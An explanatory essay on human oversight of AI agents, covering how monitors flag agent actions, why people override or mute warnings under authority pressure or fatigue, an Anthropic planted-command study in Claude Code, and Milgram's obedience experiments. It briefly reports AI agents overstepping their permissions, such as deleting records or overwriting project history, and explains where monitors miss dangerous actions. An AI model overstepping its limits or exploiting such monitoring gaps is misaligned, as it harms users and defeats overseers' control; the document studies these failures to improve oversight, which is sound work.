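# When a Person in Authority Overrides an Automated Safety Warning: Evidence and Design for Human Oversight of AI

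## What counts as an override, and how authority enters

Many safety arrangements pair an automated system that warns of danger with a person who is allowed to override the warning. Aircraft, hospitals and power stations have worked this way for decades. Companies now do the same with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks through many actions. The person is there because automated warnings are often wrong. But people also override warnings that are right, sometimes because somebody senior wants the work to go on.

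A *warning* (also an alert or a flag) is a signal from an automated system that an action or situation may be dangerous. An *override* is a decision to proceed, or to let something continue, despite a warning. Few experiments have varied both an automated warning and whether a superior contradicts it, so most conclusions about the combination rest on separate studies of alarms and of obedience.

### The parts of the arrangement

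In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to move its customers' records to a new database. A second AI system, the monitor, checks the agent's actions before they run. One evening, the agent issues a command to delete the old copy of the records, and the monitor flags it because nothing shows that the new copy is complete. The engineer on duty sees the flag. The project lead, who has promised to finish by morning, wants the work to continue.

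The engineer sees the monitor's warning. The lead holds *override authority*, the recognised permission to set a warning aside. The customers are harmed if their records are lost, but they have no say that evening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the layer in which people do a task with an AI system from the layer in which people oversee it. The paper adds that these are roles, and one person can fill several. The lead has a role in both layers and is responsible both for finishing the job and for stopping it.

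*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the usual reason for waiting for a flag, which is that agents now take too many actions for humans to approve each one. It proposes that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. A monitor's flag is one way to pick those points. Some flags arrive only after the action, and overriding them means leaving the result in place. For example, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, IT Brief Australia reported.

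A *soft stop* lets the user continue after seeing the warning, while a *hard stop* blocks the user unless someone else releases it. A product's label may not show which kind it has. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a category of "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside address. Its automated check should never approve these actions, so the category is a hard stop for the agent. It is a soft stop for the user, who can switch to another mode or run the command themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

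### How much a single warning is worth

A warning is *true* if the action it flags is dangerous and *false* otherwise. The monitor's *detection rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. To judge how likely a given flag is to be true, the engineer needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of warnings that are true. This depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are dangerous.

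Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of about 109 warnings, 9 are true, or 8%. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives the general form:

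positive predictive value = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.08

Better detection barely raises the share of warnings that are true. Even if the monitor caught all 10 dangerous actions, only 9% of its warnings would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise that share to nearly half. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that watches computer systems for intruders. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that even a sensitive collision alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no crash is coming, because crashes are rare. Neither study concerned AI agents, but the same arithmetic applies to any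 rare danger.

Reducing false warnings usually means missing more dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a working monitor. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check, which re-examines only what the first has flagged, lowered the false-warning rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so the 17% is a rough figure, equal to about nine missed actions. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, as in the invented case, the first check alone would produce about 860 warnings, 1% of them true. The two checks together would produce about 48 warnings, 17% of them true.

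A warning that is right only 8% of the time still raises the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, which is reason enough to check before deleting customers' records. Such warnings are easy to dismiss because a lead who overrides every flag will be right about eleven times in twelve. Someone who dismisses ten in a row has roughly a 40% chance of seeing no harm, if the flags are independent, and may gain a reputation for good judgement.

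### Three routes by which authority defeats a warning

The lead may dismiss the flag personally. This route is the easiest to trace if the system logs who released the command. The lead has permission to do this and may have good grounds. But the lead's rank tends to end the discussion, and an engineer with doubts has nowhere to take them unless the process provides a next step.

On another evening the engineer gives in and overrides the warning, perhaps because the lead says to carry on, or perhaps because the lead says nothing and the engineer remembers how the last delay was received. *Authority pressure* is the influence of a superior's instruction, presence or expected disapproval on what someone does about a warning. It stems from the *authority gradient*, the difference in rank or standing that makes a junior person reluctant to challenge a senior one. The log records the override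 under the engineer's name and shows none by the lead.

An audit can miss this second route. Gaube and colleagues list what overseers need before they can intervene, including authority, meaning access and permissions, and separately willingness, which depends on tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. Pressure from above affects willingness but not permissions, so a reviewer who checks only whether the engineer could have halted the agent will find no problem.

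In the remaining route, someone in charge mutes the monitor or raises its threshold before any warning appears. Suppose the lead, tired of interruptions, raised the threshold months ago, so that the monitor now catches 60% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. Over 10,000 actions, the warnings drop from 109 to 26, and the share that are true rises from 8% to 23%. Every number the engineer sees has improved, but the number of dangerous actions that pass without a flag has risen from 1 to 4. If the deletion is one of those 4, no warning appears that night, so there is nothing for anyone to override.

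Somebody has to set thresholds, and loosening them can be sound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* favours relaxing approval requirements for agents whose performance data show that they are reliable. A deadline is a different kind of reason, because it is not evidence of reliability. People find setting thresholds hard even when nobody is pressing them. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) identifies two obstacles: users react strongly to false warnings, and the information that a good setting requires is difficult to collect.

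Muting is common among users of coding agents. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users chose to silence the prompts themselves, so the figures don't measure the influence of rank. But administrators can also choose the starting mode for a whole organisation, or turn off the automated check.

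Something the person in charge said earlier can have a similar effect, even if no one changes a setting. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as consent to it. In one case, it wrongly took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Telling authority pressure from other causes

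The lead's rank may have had nothing to do with the engineer's decision to let the deletion run. To tell whether authority played a part in an override, we can ask whether the same person would have set the warning aside if the superior had been absent or silent.

Suppose this was the fortieth flag of the day and the engineer clicked through without reading it. That is *warning fatigue*, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing many that were false, irrelevant or repeated. Or suppose the engineer compared the two databases, found the new copy complete and judged the flag false. That is reasoned disagreement, and the arrangement includes a person so that such judgments can be made. In both cases, the engineer would have done the same if the lead had been on holiday.

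Legitimate decision rights need more care because we must first establish whose decision it was. If the company's rules reserve deletions for the lead, an engineer who passes the flag up and carries out the answer has not set a warning aside. The lead has, and we must then ask whether the lead would have done the same without a director asking for news every hour. Organisations deliberately attach such rights to rank. For example, NVIDIA scores its AI models for risk from one to five, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that a score of four requires a business unit leader's approval and a score of five an independent committee's. A leader who gives that approval after reading the risk assessment is following the rules, but it is authority pressure if an assessor lowers the score to suit the leader.

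A superior's remark can carry information as well as rank. If the lead truthfully says that a test that morning showed the copy to be complete, the engineer may be responding to that fact and would have done the same if a colleague had reported it. The comparison should therefore give the engineer the same facts and remove only the rank. An engineer who expects to be blamed the next day is also under pressure, even if the lead is absent or says nothing, so "absent or silent" has to mean that the engineer expects no disapproval.

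Whether authority caused a single override is usually a judgement, because nobody can rerun the evening without the lead. Over many warnings, one can compare rates. If engineers set aside 60% of flags when working alone and 75% of similar flags when a lead has asked them to continue (again, invented figures), authority accounts for 15 of the 75 percentage points, and the other 60 have some other cause.

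That baseline can be substantial. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3. In some rounds, a red cue signaled that the digit was present and a green cue that it was absent. They measured compliance as how much a red cue changed a student's readiness to report the digit, compared with rounds without cues. The students gave the cues some weight, but too little. In every condition, they would have told the images apart better by following the cue alone. No superior was contradicting the cue, so the study shows that people can give a warning too little weight without pressure from authority. The size of the effect will not carry over to a monitor whose warnings are true 8% of the time, because in this laboratory task half of the images contained the digit and at least three in four red cues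 were true.

### The opposite error

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction. The engineer would make an error of omission by letting a visibly reckless command through because the monitor had not flagged it, and an error of commission by halting the move on a false flag after seeing proof that the new copy was complete. Kahn and colleagues also recount the British Post Office affair, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong. In that case the institution used its authority to back the automated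 output, and people needed to be more willing to override it.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*, and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. An oversight arrangement has to guard against both because reducing one can increase the other. If the company turns every flag into a hard stop that only an outside reviewer can release, the lead can no longer dismiss the 9 true warnings, but about 100 harmless actions must also wait, and a reviewer who defers to the monitor will block them permanently. If anyone can continue with one click, false warnings cause little delay, but true ones are just as easy to dismiss. Which error does more damage depends on how much harm a missed danger and a needless halt would each cause.

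Overreliance and deference to authority also need different remedies. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional. Someone who defers to a superior usually knows that a warning is on the screen, so a reminder to pay attention is unlikely to help.

A person overseeing an AI agent has two automated systems to trust, the agent and its monitor, and trust in one can lead them to ignore the other. A lead impressed by the agent's record may dismiss the monitor's flag. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar case from 2016, in which the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Both decisions are overrides and also cases of automation bias, but authority pressure plays no part in them, because the lead or driver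 would have ignored the warning even without a superior present.

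## Finding out how many warnings are dismissed from habit

People dismiss many warnings even when nobody senior is pressing them to, and any effect of authority adds to that baseline. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, laboratory alarm tasks and computer security, so applying it to the oversight of AI agents takes some judgement. An August 2026 Anthropic study is more directly relevant because its participants were supervising a coding agent. None of these studies varied what a superior said.

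Warning fatigue can have several causes. People may stop noticing a familiar warning, learn that warnings are usually false, or have too much else to do. The remedy depends on the cause. Redesigning a warning may help if people have stopped noticing it, but will do little if they have read it and learned to distrust it.

### Habituation to a repeated warning

*Habituation* is a declining response to a repeated stimulus. The first time a warning box appears, the viewer has to work out what it is. The next time, the brain recognises the pattern and spends less effort on it, which neuroscientists call repetition suppression. After enough showings, a person may identify the box by its shape and click the usual button without reading it. Repetition alone can cause this, even if every warning is true.

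Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people security warnings while scanning their brains with functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, ran a similar experiment over five days and found that the pattern held throughout.

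People can recognise a familiar warning with little effort and still obey it, so reduced activity in the visual system doesn't prove that they disobeyed. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore added a three-week field experiment in which people received permission warnings on their phones. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially, but it fell much more slowly among users whose warnings were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed each time. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) put the gain at about 20 percent. This is good evidence of habituation, because people who had decided that the warnings were useless would have little reason to follow one just because it looked different.

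The hospital evidence is less clear. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. If clinicians were habituating, their response to a new reminder should have peaked early and then declined. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, showed that pattern, and the decline probably came from patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

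Six reminders are few, and the researchers measured acceptance by the month. If habituation begins at the second exposure, as the brain scans suggest, much of it could happen before the first month ended. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study that did find a slow decline, in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

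### Learning that warnings are usually false

Someone who acts on several warnings and finds nothing wrong will expect the next one to be false too. This is the *cry-wolf effect*. It can affect people who read every word, because false warnings lower their estimate of the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are true.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, a habit called *probability matching*. The rest answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

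Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a student who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would at least catch all the real faults. In the invented database monitor case, about 8% of the flags were true. An engineer who acted on a random 8% of the 109 flags would check about 9 and, on average, stop fewer than one of the 9 dangerous actions.

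People respond to alarms much better when they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) report four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant where the share of true alarms varied from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. They ended up responding to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all when 70% or more were true.

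Those averages combine people who behaved very differently. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Ignoring nearly every alarm was a sensible way to earn points when most alarms were false, because the experiment penalised a missed fault and a needless response equally. It would be a bad policy for an engineer who could lose customers' records by ignoring a true warning but only a few minutes by checking a false one.

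In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check each alarm against the plant's data, which took them away from their other work for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. When the check took nearly twice as long, people checked only slightly less often.

The participants were paid students in short sessions, and their check always gave the correct answer. Still, the result suggests that people won't necessarily dismiss warnings when few are true, if they can quickly check which ones are. For the database monitor, showing the record counts for both copies beside the flag might make that check quick.

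However, people's responses to warnings do not always depend on how reliable the warnings are. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warning cues whether or not the cues were fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms.

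The seriousness of the danger may also matter. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that false alarms were tolerable "for things that are more serious." Another often disagreed with the hospital's flag for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and could not recall ever catching a new case because of it. But one person sees too few cases of a rare danger to judge a warning system well from experience.

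### Workload

Judging a warning takes time and attention that the person also needs for whatever they were already doing. Someone short of both is likely to fall back on a quick default, usually to carry on.

In their fourth experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave participants another task to do as well. Participants could still check alarms, but when only 10% were true they now ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking remained the most common response. When 70% were true, the extra work made participants more willing to obey alarms without checking. Busy participants relied more on their expectations about whether an alarm was true, so a heavy workload can increase automation bias as well as dismissal.

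In the clinicians' records, the number of warnings mattered more than the amount of other work. Ancker and colleagues found no link between accepting alerts and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any reminder. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop in that likelihood. More than a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts were such repeats.

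A yearly count of visits is a poor measure of how rushed any one visit was, and the researchers had no data on time pressure. However, *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine interview and survey studies, reports that shorter consultations kept general practitioners from dealing with many of their alerts. An alert can also fail because it appears at the wrong moment, even when the clinician isn't rushed. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and getting an alert about something else, which was not a priority at that moment.

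Overloaded staff may also disable warnings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes hospitals where staff turned off some alarms because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them.

### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Hospitals have the largest records of people overriding warnings, because prescribing software logs each response. A drug-interaction alert, for instance, appears when a doctor prescribes a medicine that may react badly with another the patient is taking. In most systems researchers have studied, the alert is a soft stop, which means the doctor can continue after choosing a reason from a list.

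*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90%. Its I², a measure of inconsistency between studies, was 100%, so practically all the variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Neither average is therefore a good guess for any particular hospital, let alone for a company's AI monitor.

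Some recent figures are higher still. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a 98% override rate for 850,672 medication alerts that same year.

Clinicians can override targeted alerts far less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%) for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. The rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, with no significant change over the period, so clinicians did not become more likely to dismiss the alerts over five years of use. The rate varied by specialty, from 4% in emergency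 medicine to 57% in rheumatology. Because these were different alerts in a different setting, better targeting may not fully explain the lower override rate.

Many overrides are sound. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, most of which had pharmacists or doctors go back over the overrides and judge them against published guidance. The results varied greatly with the type of alert:

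| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |

Part of that variation may come from the reviewers' standards. In three studies of interaction overrides in intensive care units, reviewers found 82% of the overrides appropriate in one, 84% in another and none in the third. Pairs of reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but they were applying the same criteria. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread in the newer literature, where reviewers called anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate.

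An appropriate override also doesn't prove that the doctor thought carefully, because a doctor who clicks through without reading will be right whenever the alert is false. The recorded reasons don't help much. The most common one, "will monitor," takes a single click and doesn't commit the doctor to anything the software can check. Some alerts also list "advice from a consultant" as a reason. This shows that another doctor's view played a part, but not whether the prescriber was persuaded by that doctor's knowledge or deferred to their standing.

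Few studies measured what happened to the patients. Only five of O'Sullivan's 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked at adverse drug events, and according to the review, all five found an increase after inappropriate overrides.

### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

An override rate mixes the dismissal of false warnings, which is desirable, with the dismissal of true ones. If *p* is the share of warnings that are true, *t* the share of true warnings that people override and *u* the share of false warnings that they override, then:

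override rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*u*

A log gives the override rate on the left, but *p*, *t* and *u* are all unknown until someone finds out which warnings were true. Take the monitor that issued 109 flags, 9 of them true, and suppose that two engineers have each overridden 100:

| | False flags overridden | True flags overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every flag and judges correctly | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9 | 92% |
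| Clicks through flags at random | about 92 of 100 | about 8 of 9 | 92% |

A manager who looks only at the override rate will see no difference between the first engineer, who did the job perfectly, and the second, who let nearly every dangerous action through. A target override rate of, say, 50% would make the first engineer's decisions worse, because the engineer could meet it only by blocking dozens of harmless actions.

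Medical researchers have mostly reported numbers that don't distinguish warnings dismissed from habit from those dismissed after thought. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*. Only one review gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reported override rates, while three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

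Ray and colleagues suggest comparing how often people override different types of alert. People who click through everything should override all types at about the same rate. In one study they discuss, clinicians made the most inappropriate overrides on drug-interaction alerts but did not override those alerts most often. This suggests that they misjudged the danger of drug interactions in particular. Stating the severity more clearly might help, whereas showing fewer alerts could remove some that patients needed.

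In the drug-allergy figures from 2023, clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. By this test, such similar rates suggest fatigue, but they could also occur if almost all of the alerts were false, for example because the patients had taken the drugs before without trouble. Only a review of individual cases could distinguish between the two explanations.

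Training and confidence can change the rate too. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, after adjusting for the complexity of their patients and the share of repeated alerts. The researchers suggest that this is because nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely and have less training in pharmacology, rather than because of professional rank. Even so, nurse practitioners accepted only 0.9% of alerts, and physicians 0.2%.

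Ray and colleagues propose that a better measure of fatigue is a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. For an AI monitor, someone would have to establish the right answer for a sample of flags from the first weeks, then do the same for a later sample. Nobody has yet validated the measure. It could also miss people who were already clicking through warnings during the baseline period, perhaps from habits formed with other software.

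### A planted command in a coding session

A *planted warning* is a test warning, with a known right answer, that someone inserts into ordinary work to see how people respond. It avoids the problem with override rates because the tester already knows the danger is real. Anthropic used a closely related method to compare human reviewers with the classifier that automatically checks the agent's actions in Claude Code.

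The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was of interest. They worked with the agent in a specially built environment, where it asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed.

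The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including all but 6 of the 143 that the testers blocked. With so many participants, chance would move the testers' figure by only about two percentage points either way. Judging the classifier's 89% also requires a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for this experiment, although an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's internal use.

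People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester got only one planted command, so this compares testers who got it early with others who got it late. The two groups may have differed in other ways, for example if the fastest clickers were the ones who reached 50 prompts. The late commands were probably no harder to recognise, as the classifier's rate stayed flat throughout.

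The fall fits warning fatigue, but we can't tell from the study which mechanism was responsible. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen the same box many times, had learned that the requests were harmless, and may have been tired. Fatigue within the session also doesn't explain most of the failures. People approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, and that share later rose by about 12 percentage points. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their everyday work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage.

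Users rarely say no in ordinary use either. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people can review an agent's work critically when they are asked less often and about something they care about. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and approving nearly all individual commands could be correct because most are harmless. The planted command is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97% approval rate.

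Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using another AI model to grade the harm. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, and people who choose different modes may give the agent different tasks.

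Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it makes the product and published these results while announcing that the classifier would become the default. The test environment could also have biased the human figure in either direction, since testers may take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them and less when the code is not their own. Anthropic had cautioned in its earlier account that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

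The study's most important limit for the question of overrides is that the testers saw ordinary permission prompts, in which the agent asked to run a command without warning that the command was dangerous. A tester who approved it had failed to spot a danger, whereas an engineer who dismisses a monitor's flag has been told about one. People might well respond better to an explicit warning that appears rarely and includes a reason. The study didn't measure this, so the 13.6% is not an estimate of how often people would heed such a warning.

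No superior took part either, and adding one to the same experiment would show little about the effect of authority. Testers working alone approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so an instruction to carry on could raise that figure by at most 14 percentage points, and by only about 5 late in a session, even if the pressure were strong. To measure the effect properly, an experimenter would need warnings that most people heed when working alone.

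## Estimating what a superior's word adds

No published experiment appears to have given two groups the same automated warning, had a superior tell one group to carry on, and compared how often each group overrode the warning. Any estimate therefore has to come from settings where people had some other reason to stop, such as a victim's screams, the dose limit on a medicine label or smoke filling a room. A few newer experiments set a person's advice against a machine's, but that person is rarely a superior.

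### Milgram's orders

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran 23 versions of an experiment, nearly all of them at Yale University. A volunteer, called the teacher, tested a learner's memory and pressed a switch to punish each mistake with what appeared to be an electric shock. The labeled voltage rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but in the baseline version the teacher heard him cry out from the next room and demand to be let go. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. In that version, 25 of 40 teachers continued to 450 volts.

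In this comparison, the learner's cries are the reason to stop and the experimenter is the superior. The closest thing to a control group is a version in which the experimenter let the teachers choose the shock level. Only 1 of 40 reached 450 volts, compared with 62.5% in the baseline, so the instruction to go on seems to account for 60 percentage points of the baseline rate.

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts for each version against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. These versions matter most for warnings:

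| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47% to 76% |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0% to 13% |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 12% to 38% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 24% to 53% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
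| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% | 80% to 97% |

In the telephone version, the experimenter told the teacher to carry on alone, then left and gave any further orders by phone. Obedience fell by 40 percentage points. Milgram noticed that some teachers gave weaker shocks than the rules required while assuring the experimenter that they were following the procedure, which let them disobey without an argument.

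The two fellow teachers who refused were actors. After they stopped, the experimenter urged the real volunteer to continue, and 36 of 40 volunteers stopped before the end. Having one experimenter say stop while another said continue had about as strong an effect. According to Milgram's 1974 book, 18 of 20 volunteers in the first part of that session stopped at the shock where the experimenters first disagreed. The 4 of 20 in the table come from a second part, which allowed shocks up to 450 volts.

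Individual comparisons are rough with groups this small, so Haslam and colleagues pooled 740 participants from 21 versions and estimated the separate effect of each feature. The experimenter's absence cut the odds of going to 450 volts to about a third, disagreement between experimenters cut them to about an eighth, and refusal by peers cut them to about a twelfth. Pooling can't fix the design, however, because Milgram invented new versions as he went along and some features appear in only one of them. The analysis also found that people obeyed a fellow volunteer more readily than a scientist when other features were held constant, but the researchers suspect this odd result is unreliable.

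Milgram also varied the reason to stop. When the learner didn't cry out, 26 of 40 teachers continued to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 when he did. When he mentioned heart trouble at the start and complained about it later, 26 of 40 continued to the end with one pair of actors and 20 of 40 with another. The learner's position had a clearer effect. With him in the same room, 16 of 40 teachers continued to the end, and when they had to hold his hand to the shock plate, 12 of 40 did. If the same holds for automated warnings, wording a flag more strongly may have little effect when a superior insists. That is a guess from a very different setting, and with groups of 40, a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points could easily go undetected.

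### Later replications

Ethics committees no longer let researchers put volunteers through Milgram's full procedure, so *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be released. Of Milgram's teachers who went past that point in a comparable version, 79% continued to the end, so willingness to go on after 150 volts predicts going to the end fairly well. Burger found that 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's version. The difference could easily be due to chance.

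Burger then added a fellow teacher who refused to go on, and 19 of 30 people (63%) still continued. Milgram's rebellious peers had a much stronger effect, but there were two of them, and Burger's single refuser quit at 90 volts, before the learner had asked to stop. A colleague who objects early and alone may therefore give less support for refusing than Milgram's result suggests.

Polish researchers have found even higher rates. Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people (90%) pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found the same rate among 40 people in the standard role. They suspected that participants would obey less if they taught the learner the material before testing him, and the results partly supported this. The Polish studies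 counted people who pressed the switch at 150 volts, whereas Burger counted people who were prepared to go beyond it, so the difference between 90% and 70% doesn't show that Poles are more obedient.

Together, these replications make it unlikely that Milgram's result was specific to America in 1961. They provide less evidence about the size of the effect, because none repeated the version in which teachers chose the shock level.

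### Why people went on

Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state," in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and leave the responsibility with that person. W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook account, lists more ordinary motives. The volunteers had accepted payment and felt obliged to do their part in return, some wanted to help science, and they wanted to avoid the experimenter's disapproval.

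Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher dispute the word "obedience." They argue that the teachers continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the research worthwhile. With a colleague, they asked social psychologists and students to judge how strongly each of 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would lead a teacher to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. More teachers tended to go to the end in the versions judged to favour identifying with the experimenter, although some of the raters may already have known the results.

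Their other evidence is the wording of the experimenter's prompts. The last of the four standard prompts, "You have no other choice, you must go on," is the plainest order, and in Burger's replication nobody who heard it continued. But only people who had already resisted three prompts heard the fourth, so they may have been likely to stop whatever it said. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney addressed this problem in 2014 with an online experiment that gave each participant only one kind of prompt. People persisted longest when the prompt appealed to the needs of the science, and gave up sooner the more it resembled an order. However, the task was only to apply unkind adjectives to groups of people, which is much milder than hurting someone who is screaming.

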